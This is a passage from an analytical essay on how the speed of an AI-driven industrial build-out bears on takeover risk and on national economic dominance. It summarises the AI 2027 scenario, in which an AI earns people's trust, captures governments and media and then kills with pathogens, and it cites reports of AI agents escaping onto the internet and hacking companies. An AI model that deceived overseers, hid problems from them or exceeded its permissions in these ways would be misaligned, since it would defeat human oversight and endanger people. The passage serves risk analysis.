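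Kaveh's point about detection hardly applies to the factories in *AI 2027*, because people build them openly and willingly. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that superintelligent AI could use workers' phones to coach them through construction tasks, even if they are unskilled. He also expects enormous pressure to build a robot economy, because whoever did so first would gain huge economic and military advantages. According to an interview summary, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, he imagines converting car factories to make robots and expects a robot economy within months.

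Willing builders would make secrecy unnecessary, and probably some of the permits too. The builders would still have to wait for concrete to harden and transformers to arrive. American companies take six to ten months to refit a car plant, so a timeline of months is plausible for the first converted factories but not for the mines and chip plants that supply them. The evidence on AI coaching is mixed.

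Detection matters more for the killing itself. The AI in *AI 2027* has to infect almost everyone with a dozen pathogens before anyone realises. But by then it has captured governments and the media, so the people who might notice would rely on it for information. Kaveh's argument is stronger against an AI that tried this before it had that much control.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

New industry could be dangerous even if people remained firmly in charge of it. Military power depends on industrial capacity, and Binder argues that a small country with automated factories could field far more firepower than a populous country without them.

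If two countries follow the same growth path and one starts *L* years earlier, its output is larger by a factor of

2^(*L*/*T*),

where *T* is the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Advantage from a two-year lead | Lead needed for four times the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 times | 2 years |
| 3 years | 1.6 times | 6 years |
| 7 years | 1.2 times | 14 years |
| 25 years | 1.06 times | 50 years |

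If two countries' economies both doubled every year, a two-year lead would make one four times the size of the other. The same lead would matter very little if they grew like South Korea's. Even with yearly doubling, the leader would stay only four times as large. For one country to leave the rest behind completely, growth has to speed up as the economy gets larger.

Davidson thinks it might, because a larger automated economy can make more robots and do more research. His illustration uses the formula

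*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is starting output and *k* sets the pace. The growth rate at any moment is *kY*, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. Suppose one country has 60% of world output and starts growing at 30% a year, while the others together have 40% and start at 20%. After three years, the leader's output has risen tenfold and everyone else's has risen 2.5-fold, which gives the leader 86% of the total. The formula can't hold for long, since it gives the leader infinite output after three years and four months.

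The leader needs to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade with each other, act as one larger economy and grow faster. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

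Davidson's main worry about his own argument is that technology spreads, as it did during the catch-up growth of Japan and China. The leading country's AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. An American AI system might teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots there.

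He replies that a leader could still outgrow the rest of the world if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop technology spreading. It would have to block profitable exports as well as spies and hackers. He thinks this could happen if a small group seized power, or if America and its allies extended their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. He is tentative about these conclusions, and he doesn't consider the possibility that rivals would attack before they fell too far behind.

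How much copying helps rivals depends on how long it takes. If output doubled every year and rivals were one year behind, the leader would produce twice as much as a rival of similar size. If they were six years behind, roughly the gap between fast and slow adopters of personal computers, the leader would produce 64 times as much. Even copying that is quick by historical standards could therefore leave rivals far behind.

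The Chinese steel plants also suggest a leader might not need to stop every export. Davidson considers it unrealistic to prevent rivals from buying a robot and taking it apart. But plants that received Soviet machines without training gained little from them, so withholding AI advice could slow rivals more than withholding the machines. This would work less well against a country with good AI systems of its own.

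### What slow building would give

Slow building would lengthen the time during which AI systems depended on people. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, describes two kinds of constraint that sceptics expect. Limits such as shortages of computing power would slow the improvement of AI, while construction times and regulation would slow its effect on the economy. If both are serious, the change would take decades. If only construction is slow, the world could have superintelligent AI for years before it had an industry that could run without people.

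Governments could use those years to test AI systems, agree on rules or change course. To show the value of time, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the twentieth century running ten times faster in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a 24-hour limit would have led to a different and much riskier decision.

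Construction is also hard to hide. Officials in *AI 2027* consider a treaty on AI partly because large data centres are easy to spot. But a satellite image can't show who really controls a robot factory or what its owners will do with the robots.

Large plants also need permission, such as a building permit, approval to connect to the grid or, for a reactor like Barakah, an operating licence. Officials can refuse any of these, but in *AI 2027* they have no reason to, because the factories make people rich and the AI appears trustworthy. The AI waits unusually long before attacking, and people trust it more each week. Extra time helps only if people use it to look for problems that a patient AI would try to hide.

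### Harms that could arrive sooner

Building speed offers almost no protection against an AI that uses existing computers, laboratories and institutions. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, who campaign against building superintelligence, recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026) that in July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet without permission and began hacking other companies. The agents needed no new factories, so the example is relevant whatever one thinks of the writers' wider case.

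Some recent warnings leave too little time to build much new industry. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover on the same timescale. Even the low estimate for building a large plant is 14 months, so if these warnings are right, the danger would come before a plant ordered today could open. Franzen doubts that AI will kill everyone and worries more about people using it to oppress and kill others, which could also start without new industry.

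The timing of these harms is also uncertain. Epoch AI's complaint about missing development estimates applies to bioweapons too. An extremely dangerous bioweapon may take many slow experiments to develop, but it would not require a new steel industry.

### Pressure to remove the delays

Governments might not keep the delays that protect them. Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but not to stop it. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighboring one. If America refused them and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both refused, they would still have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology.

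The pressure to skip safety checks would depend on how fast leaders expected output to grow. If a government expected output to double every seven years, it could spend two extra years on checks and its rival would have only 1.2 times its output. If it expected output to double every year, the same delay would give its rival four times its output. Delays would therefore be hardest to keep when growth was fastest, which is also when people would most need time to think. Leaders might drop the checks because of a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

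Binder may underestimate how much a few countries could do together. He argues that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, but Davidson's point about chips suggests otherwise, at least at first. A country that welcomed robots would still need chips from abroad, and the machines for making them. If the supplying countries agreed to withhold these, others would have to learn to make their own. China needed about ten years of serious work to make the Spey jet engine, even with the complete drawings, though good AI advice might shorten such an effort considerably.
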